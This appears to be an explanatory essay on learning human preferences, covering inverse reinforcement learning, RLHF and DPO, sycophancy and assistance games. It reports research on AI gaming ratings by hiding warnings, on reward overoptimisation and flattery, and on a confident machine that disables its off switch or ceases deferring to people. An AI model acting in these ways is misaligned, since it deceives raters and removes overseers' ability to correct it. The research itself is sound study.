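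Suppose a machine coaxes Ana into having coffee every day. Her behaviour could mean that she is rational and her reward now favours coffee, but it fits equally well with her reward being unchanged and the machine having overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her actions have high regret by her own reward. This definition separates manipulation from help, which the model of changing preferences could not do, but someone must first decide which explanation of Ana's behaviour is correct.

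### Modelling particular mistakes

The standard assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise, but this fails when their mistakes follow a pattern. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. Nobody infers that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, and an engineer who knows this can build it into the model of how the person plans.

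Researchers have built planners of this kind to model short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about the effects of one's actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds biases in attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes a person has a single reward but plans further ahead in some situations than in others.

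A mistake that the engineer understands can even help show what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with a prize in each direction. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever prize is bigger, and so reveals nothing about the prizes. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the bigger prize, revealing which one it is.

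If the engineer assumes the wrong kind of mistake, the machine can misjudge what the person wants. Shah and colleagues point out that if we attribute the graduate student's behavior to hyperbolic discounting, we may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

The engineer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, and a robot that doesn't realise this wrongly infers that she values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot takes her choice for the worst one available and moves its estimate towards the opposite of her true reward. If Ana doesn't know there is decaf in the cupboard, a machine that assumes she does will conclude that she drinks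 coffee for the caffeine.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Because nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They used a neural network that takes a map of the world and a reward and produces a policy. In one version, they trained the network on tasks where they knew the person's reward, until it reproduced the person's behaviour. They then froze the network and, in new tasks, adjusted the reward until its output matched what the person did.

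Shah and colleagues' method for separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because a person who always minimises −R also plans in the same way everywhere and behaves just like one who maximises R. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

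A 2019 study tested the idea on simulated people crossing a grid, some of whom discounted future rewards hyperbolically, misjudged the risk of slipping or saw only nearby rewards. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning. A better network might well remove those errors, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

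Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how badly people perform. They take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared bound ε on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible, and keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. They prove that enough demonstrators with varied behaviour can narrow this set to reward functions that make the ideal policy optimal or nearly optimal, even if none of the demonstrators comes close to that policy.

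We can try this on Ana alone. Suppose coffee is worth r and tea is worth 1 − r, with r between 0 and 1. Ana chooses coffee 80% of the time. Compared with always choosing the better drink, she loses 0.8(1 − 2r) on average if tea is better and 0.2(2r − 1) if coffee is better.

- With ε = 0.8, every value of r is allowed.
- With ε = 0.3, r must be at least 0.31.
- With ε = 0.1, r must lie between 0.44 and 0.75.

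Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so only the bound narrows the possibilities. Even the strictest bound does not determine which drink she likes more.

Ana can tell the machine which cups were mistakes, but believing her requires another, very ordinary, normative assumption. Her answer is itself more behaviour, and a planner that reproduces everything she does can also reproduce everything she says.

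Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that asking people about their values is enough. People's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. The two also cite a 1974 study by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. This evidence shows that testimony is unstable, but not that it is useless. Asking Ana whether she likes coffee would quickly rule out β = −1, though asking whether yesterday's cup was a mistake would settle less, because her answer depends on the time of day.

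### False beliefs and odd tastes

People also choose badly because they have their facts wrong. Suppose Ana thinks the coffee button works with probability q, and that a failed press leaves her with tea, which is worth 0. With β = 1, her choices show only that q × R(coffee) = 1.39. If she trusts the button completely, coffee is worth 1.39 to her. If she thinks it works half the time, coffee is worth 2.77. Suppose hot chocolate is worth 2 to her, and the machine has the correct information that the button always works. It should pour chocolate in the first case and coffee in the second.

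Economists have faced this problem for decades in a field called dynamic discrete choice, which estimates what people want from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside inverse reinforcement learning and explain why behaviour can't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. By their count, the things to be inferred contain

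1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|.

For Ana's hall and kitchen, with two actions in each, that means inferring 11 numbers from 2.

One common way out is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That would be a poor assumption if Ana gave up coffee because of a misreported medical trial. Another way is to find a case where the reward is obvious, which Ana's is not. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that takes the server's reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what servers believed about where to aim, and they blame distorted beliefs for the servers' suboptimal play.

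A third method is to assume the reward of one action in every state, such as 0 for doing nothing, and work out the other rewards from it. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits her behaviour perfectly, but it can mispredict what she would do in a different kitchen.

With a precise enough choice model, economists can recover beliefs and tastes together. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) assumes that people choose whatever looks best given what they have learned. An observer offers them a choice between an uncertain option and a sure one, and varies the size of the sure one. How often they take the sure option at each size shows how their expectations of the uncertain one vary. Choices between pairs of options then determine the distribution of their beliefs, and determine their utilities up to the usual arbitrary zero point and unit.

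*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people for whom attention is costly. In its simplest case, an observer who doesn't know people's prior beliefs can fully recover one part of their utility, but only some features of another. If the observer knows both parts, they can also infer the prior beliefs, even if those were false. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that an agent's picture of the world is only partly identifiable, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

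None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the choice model supplies the planner. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on people who can't optimise, or on how to tell whether a poor choice comes from a failure to optimise or a false belief.

### When the assumed model is nearly right

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

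The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any model of behaviour, there is a possible person who acts arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data. The person would have to favour a steering angle of 12.31 degrees while treating 12.32 quite differently, which is hard to imagine in a real driver.

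The encouraging result rules such people out. It requires the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn them towards vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model.

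Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But in their experiments, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward. They tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, as well as a bias they derived from real players.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error in the reward differently. If tea's reward is 0, a small change in coffee's reward from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses the ranking of the two drinks, but a large change from 1 to 1,000 doesn't affect it. Their measure of the distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when both rank all policies the same way.

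By this measure, Boltzmann choice and every other continuous choice model offer no guarantee against even the tiniest error in the observed behaviour. Suppose Ana takes coffee on 50.1% of mornings and the engineer estimates 49.9%. With β = 1, the inferred gap changes from +0.004 to −0.004, and the ranking flips. If her β really is 1, Ana is close to indifferent and loses almost nothing by getting the wrong drink. But if she is merely distracted in the mornings and her β is 0.004, the gap is 1 and she loses much more.

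A small error in the assumed discount factor can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. If Ana discounts at 0.90 and the engineer assumes 0.91, potential shaping with a potential of 1,000 for the kitchen leaves a spurious bonus of 10 for every step that ends there. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics, some true reward can lead to an inferred one at a distance of 0.5 or more, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

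The size of β is the only parameter the engineer can get wrong without doing harm. Assuming 2 instead of 1 shrinks Ana's gap from 1.39 to 0.69, but coffee still comes out ahead. The order would reverse only if the engineer got the sign of β wrong.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a smaller set of candidates might avoid them, as long as it still contains the true reward. In practice the method can work very well. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of travellers' preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, according to Rawat and Rust. But assuming that people choose well does little damage with drivers, because most know roughly how to get where they are going, and it is more dangerous with someone trying to break a habit.

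### People who are still learning

All of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, though people often have to find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees which actions a person tries but not how rewarding those actions were. How much the observer can learn about the person's preferences depends on how the person learns.

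A *no-regret* learner may choose badly at first, but its average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose Ana buys a machine with a dozen drinks and learns in this way which one she likes best. Each morning, the observer can guess that yesterday's drink is worth 1 and all the others 0. A machine that acts on this guess pours whatever she had the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall therefore exceeds hers by at most 1. When there are several states, the excess is at most the number of states.

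The observer can't recover the reward itself. Suppose there are two drinks and Ana takes coffee every morning from the start. She has no regret if coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, and none if both are worth ½. Whatever the observer guesses, it will be wrong by a fixed amount every morning in at least one of these cases. This matters when the coffee runs out, because the machine then needs her ranking of the drinks she never chose.

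A *Boltzmann* learner chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to her estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. She still takes worse options sometimes, and an observer can infer how much worse they are from how often she does. The observer counts how often she takes each option, finds the difference between the logarithms of the counts and divides it by β. Suppose that for ten mornings Ana thinks coffee and tea are equally good and has each five times. She then realises that coffee is worth 1.39 more and takes it 80% of the time. The inferred gap is 0 after ten mornings, 1.21 after 100 (77 coffees and 23 teas) and 1.37 after 1,000.

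Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in general, with one state or several. If the learner keeps trying every action often enough, then with high probability the largest error in any action's estimated value shrinks towards zero on average. They conjecture, but have not proved, a similar result for the error in predicted choice probabilities, which would also limit the loss from serving the predicted favourite.

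The observer has to know β, including that it isn't negative. Both models also assume that the learner's reward stays the same while she gets better at pursuing it. If Ana gradually switches from tea to coffee over her first month with the machine, these models imply that she has discovered she always liked coffee better. But she may have preferred tea until she acquired a caffeine habit.

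## Learning the goal from comparisons and ratings

An engineer who can't learn enough from what Ana does can show her two things the machine might do and ask which she prefers. Ana can often tell a good answer from a bad one even if she couldn't have written either. *Preference learning* turns many such judgements into a reward function and is now a standard part of training language models.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work with large neural networks. They credit the basic approach to earlier researchers, who had applied it to much smaller problems. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. The machine learned a reward from these choices and trained on it without access to the task's real score. After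 about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a task with no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The version for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which begins with a model π₀ that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good example answers.

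1. *Collect comparisons.* The model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A neural network gives each answer a score r(x, y). The *Bradley–Terry model* says how scores relate to choices:

   P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

   Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.
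3. *Train the language model.* Reinforcement learning changes the model's policy π to increase

   average r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

   The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets its strength.

The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If Ana prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is 1.39, as it was for coffee and tea. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those people compared. The penalty also stops the model being trained from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

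Rafailov and colleagues found a way to merge the last two steps, which they call *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + λ ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting formula predicts people's choices from the probabilities that the trained and starting models give each answer. The engineer can therefore fit the trained model's probabilities to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model gives them equal probability, and Ana prefers A 80% of the time. The trained model then answers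 A 80% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.5. DPO still has a reward, implicit in the ratio of new to old probabilities, so any doubt about what the reward measures applies to DPO too.

Developers now combine these methods with others. The recent open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many teams use judgements from AI models, which may follow written principles, instead of collecting their own human judgements. Nobody outside the companies that make the latest models knows the balance of human and AI judgements used to train them.

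### A vote among moods

In ideal conditions, comparisons reveal more than behaviour does. Suppose one person with a fixed reward compares whole courses of events, sees everything that happens in them, and chooses with Boltzmann noise of a known size. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every course up to a single constant, and therefore which policy is best.

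Language models are trained in less ideal conditions, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. A higher score for one conversation than for another therefore doesn't mean that anyone preferred the first.

The judgements also come from many people, or from one person in different moods. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Suppose that when Ana asks for coffee, the machine can remind her of her resolution (A) or pour the coffee (B). She makes 60% of her judgements when rested and 40% after a bad night.

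| | Utility when rested | Utility after a bad night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: remind her | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B: pour the coffee | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

If she always picks what she prefers at the time, she picks A in 60% of the comparisons. The reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although B has twice the average utility.

Changing the 3 in the table to 1 would not change Ana's choices, but it would lower B's average to 0.4 and make A the better answer on average. No method that uses only these choices can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

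Noise in Ana's choices can change the result. If she chose by the Bradley–Terry formula within each mood, she would pick A 73% of the time when rested but only 5% of the time after a bad night. Overall, A would win 46% of the comparisons, so the reward model would score B higher. The ranking can therefore depend on how consistent she is within moods that the engineer can't see. Asking her how strongly she prefers an answer might help, but Lambert notes that early RLHF work at Anthropic collected judgements on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer won.

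With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data cover all pairs equally, the reward model ranks options by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Suppose the machine can also offer hot water. When rested, Ana ranks the reminder first, coffee second and hot water last. After a bad night, she ranks coffee first, hot water second and the reminder last. The reminder still beats each of the others 60% of the time. Coffee beats the reminder 40% of the time and hot water every time, so its average is 70%, and the reward model now ranks coffee first.

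Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Adding hot water, which Ana never ranks first, reversed the order of the two answers she cares about. This is awkward for the engineer because the score depends on which alternatives happened to be in the dataset as well as on what Ana wants.

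The same thing happens among people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant. Raters who understand the voting rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

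Average utility may not be a better target. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of each utility function arbitrary, so adding utilities from two moods, or two people, needs a further assumption about how their units compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two targets agree when hidden context spreads the utilities of all the options in the same way.

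They propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When they scored each answer by the low end of its range, the figure for one version of their model was 13%, and that version's accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary model's. An engineer can see from the range that raters disagree, but not which raters to follow.

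### Raters who see only part of the work

A person comparing two answers may not know how the machine produced them. This matters more as language models run software and search the web out of the user's sight. Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when the machine knows the full state of the world but the rater sees only part of it and relies on beliefs about the rest to judge.

They give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. A similar problem arises in the kitchen if Ana's machine flushes its pipes overnight and she rates the result from its display. Ana values clean pipes at 4, not flushing at 0, a failed flush with a warning at −2, and a failed flush without one at −3, because she finds out later. The flush works half the time, and when it does, the display reports success. When it fails, the display shows a warning unless the machine has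 turned warnings off. If the display is blank, Ana thinks there is a one-third chance of a hidden failure and a two-thirds chance that the machine didn't try, so she values a blank display at −1.

| Policy | True average value | Average value as it looks to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Flush with warnings on | 1 | 1 |
| Flush with warnings off | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't flush | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train the machine to turn the warnings off. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation* because, compared with the best policy, the machine increases both the rater's overestimate and its own apparent value. The definition depends only on the rater's errors and the apparent value, so a machine can meet it without intending to deceive. If Ana put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds, honest warnings would look best.

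Suspicious raters create a different problem. If Ana assumed that a quiet machine had done nothing, the machine might learn to show her a long cleaning report every morning, even though she would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues call it *overjustification* when a machine accepts a real loss to correct a rater's underestimate of its performance. They prove a result for cases where the state of the world determines what the rater sees. If the policy that the rater would score highest is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with a truly best policy that the ratings would not select. The result also covers DPO.

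Even if the engineer models what Ana believes, her comparisons reveal only an average of how much she values a successful flush with the warnings on and one with them off, because the two look the same to her. Her use of the coffee button likewise revealed only an average for coffee and a jam. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in the fourth because of this kind of ambiguity.

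### Pushing the score too far

Even a reward model that is mostly right can lead training astray, because training looks for the answers with the highest scores, and these include the model's worst mistakes. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how. A language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a poor but impressive one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly and overrates the rare one. Applying the formula for the best penalised policy gives these results:

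| Strength of the penalty | Share of poor answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild training helps, because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Further training keeps raising the score but makes the answers worse, which is called *reward overoptimisation*. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it in language models by using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the learned reward kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward peaked and then fell.

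According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern has held across training methods and model sizes. It also appears in DPO, where quality can start to fall before the first pass through the data ends. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. These measurements need a gold standard, and Gao and colleagues had to choose one model's scores to serve as theirs. Their curve therefore shows one model's scores diverging from another's, and nobody can draw the same curve for what Ana wants without already having a way to measure it.

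### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, as the 2025 update of GPT-4o did. Many researchers have blamed it on preference training, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more with a user's false belief. Gentle training increases agreement when the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its corrections, but with intense training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough.

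They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They also had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less on the others.

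People's judgements lean slightly towards agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to rate how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three. The gap was often largest when agreeing was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

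But the datasets differed sharply when users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid. The lean towards agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. So what a reward model learns about agreement depends partly on whom the developers ask and how.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of flattery. They trained a small model against AI judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, which the researchers had picked as likely to reward agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with those values played down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models. This required no training, so a machine could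 flatter Ana simply because it keeps notes on her.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families at each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measure how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, how often it adopts the user's opinions, and how far its personal advice protects the user's self-image. Across the nine combinations of model family and benchmark, preference training raised the score in four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. SmolLM3, for example, adopted users' opinions 71% of the time before it was trained to imitate example answers and 92% afterwards, and preference training did not change that rate.

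These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from comparisons by DPO or a similar method, so the results may not apply to large models trained against a reward model. If some of the example answers came from older chatbots, the flattery could also be left over from those chatbots' preference training. Still, flattery rose in some cases and fell in others, as Shapira and colleagues' analysis would predict if the reward favors flattery on some prompts and penalizes it on others.

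Three of the four rises were in OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a set of comparisons made for that model. Training needed at least 75,000 of them to produce the full amount of sycophancy, but removing a random 70% of the set made no difference. The signal that produces sycophancy is spread thinly through the data, so an engineer can't simply find the flattering examples and delete them.

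### Good enough to train with

Defenders of preference learning can accept all this and reply that the score doesn't have to equal what people want, as long as it makes the model better. Lambert calls preference data a proxy, used because no one can write human preferences down as a reward function, and points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one it is compared with. Some results support this reply. In 2022, human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had no comparable training. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, human feedback trained the machine better than the task's real reward did, perhaps because people gave it credit for partial progress.

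This is a good defence of the method, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the fitted number defines Ana's preferences. The number becomes a training objective, useful as long as the engineer stops in time, and whether the trained machine aims for it is a separate question. To know when to stop, the engineer needs some other standard. In the table of penalties, λ = 0.1 is the best setting, but only the column of true quality shows this, and an engineer with a real model doesn't have that column. Engineers usually ask people to compare the new answers instead, but the same moods and the same partial view of the machine's work affect those judgments too.

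## Making the machine uncertain about the goal

With all these methods, the machine estimates what Ana wants and then pursues the estimate as if it were her actual preferences. In an *assistance game*, the machine's goal is Ana's real reward, whatever that turns out to be, and everything it learns about her is a belief it can revise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game as a formal version of the problem Wiener had raised. The game is the closest the field has come to defining a machine that serves a person's preferences.

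### The rules of the game

The two players are a person and a machine. The game consists of:

- a set of world states s
- a set of actions a_H for the person and a set of actions a_R for the machine
- a rule for how the world moves on, P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set of possible *reward parameters* θ, each describing something the person might want
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ.

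The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

In Ana's kitchen, θ could record how much she values coffee, sleep and keeping her resolutions. The machine is given the rule that turns any θ into reward, but not Ana's θ. It also doesn't adopt her tastes as it learns them. A robot can learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself.

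Information about θ is useful to the machine because the reward depends on θ, which the machine can't see. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ana wanting coffee today and 0.4 to her wanting tea. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, and asking her reduces the reward by 0.1 because it annoys her. Pouring coffee at once has an expected reward of 0.6, while asking first has 0.9, so an engineer doesn't have to program the machine to ask. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with RLHF, which rewards single answers that people rate highly and so discourages a model from asking what the user meant. The machine also gains nothing by hiding a failed pipe flush from Ana, since the shared reward depends on the pipes and not on her rating.

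The person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone who needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would take the two staples as a sign that she much prefers staples, and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

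In the best solution, she makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, because her total of 51 then beats both 92(1 − θ) for staples and 92θ for paperclips. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if nobody were learning from her, so she would mix the two only at exactly 0.5. In a simulated navigation task, a demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who chose a route to teach the robot visited both good areas, and the robot then performed better.

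This is also why it matters that the person is a player. An earlier model of assistance, by Alan Fern and colleagues, treated her as part of the environment, so it could not represent her choosing an action for what the machine would learn from it.

### The off switch

Suppose the machine is deciding whether to throw away Ana's last bag of coffee beans to help her quit. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +5 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −5. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, Ana either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch, which leaves things as they are, at 0. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this game to study when a machine would let a person stop it.

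If Ana never errs, she allows the plan exactly when it is good for her. The three choices are then worth

act at once: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1  
switch off: 0  
defer to Ana: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.

The machine should defer to a person who never errs, whatever it believes about the value U of the act. Deferring yields the larger of U and 0, so on average it is at least as good as always acting or always switching off. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad.

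Deferring pays because Ana's decision depends on what she wants. If the switch went off at random half the time, like a power cut, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the machine would do better to act at once. A person who makes mistakes is somewhere in between. If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 3 − 5e.

At e = 0.4 this falls to 1, the same as the value of acting at once, so deferring has no advantage. The machine's own chance of being wrong about the beans is also 0.4. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, a machine that leans towards acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

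Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an act worth U. The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × P(she overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the value of the act. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

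A machine serves people less well when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, even if an engineer made it very unsure of everything so that it would always defer. In the paper's simulations, this loss grew when the machine had more options to choose from.

### What happens when the machine becomes confident

The more the machine learns about Ana, the less it gains from deferring to her. The table shows this for the same stakes of +5 and −5.

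| Machine's probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to Ana if she never errs | Defer to Ana if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.75 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.95 | 4.7 |

At 99% confidence, the machine should throw out the beans without waiting, even though Ana is right 19 times in 20. It may not need to wait for her verdict at lower confidence either, if it can get the information another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the only source of information in their model. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

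The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It argues that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to learn from people, but that once the machine has learned all it can, it has no further reason to obey them. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The machine is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about that but not about whether to make paperclips.

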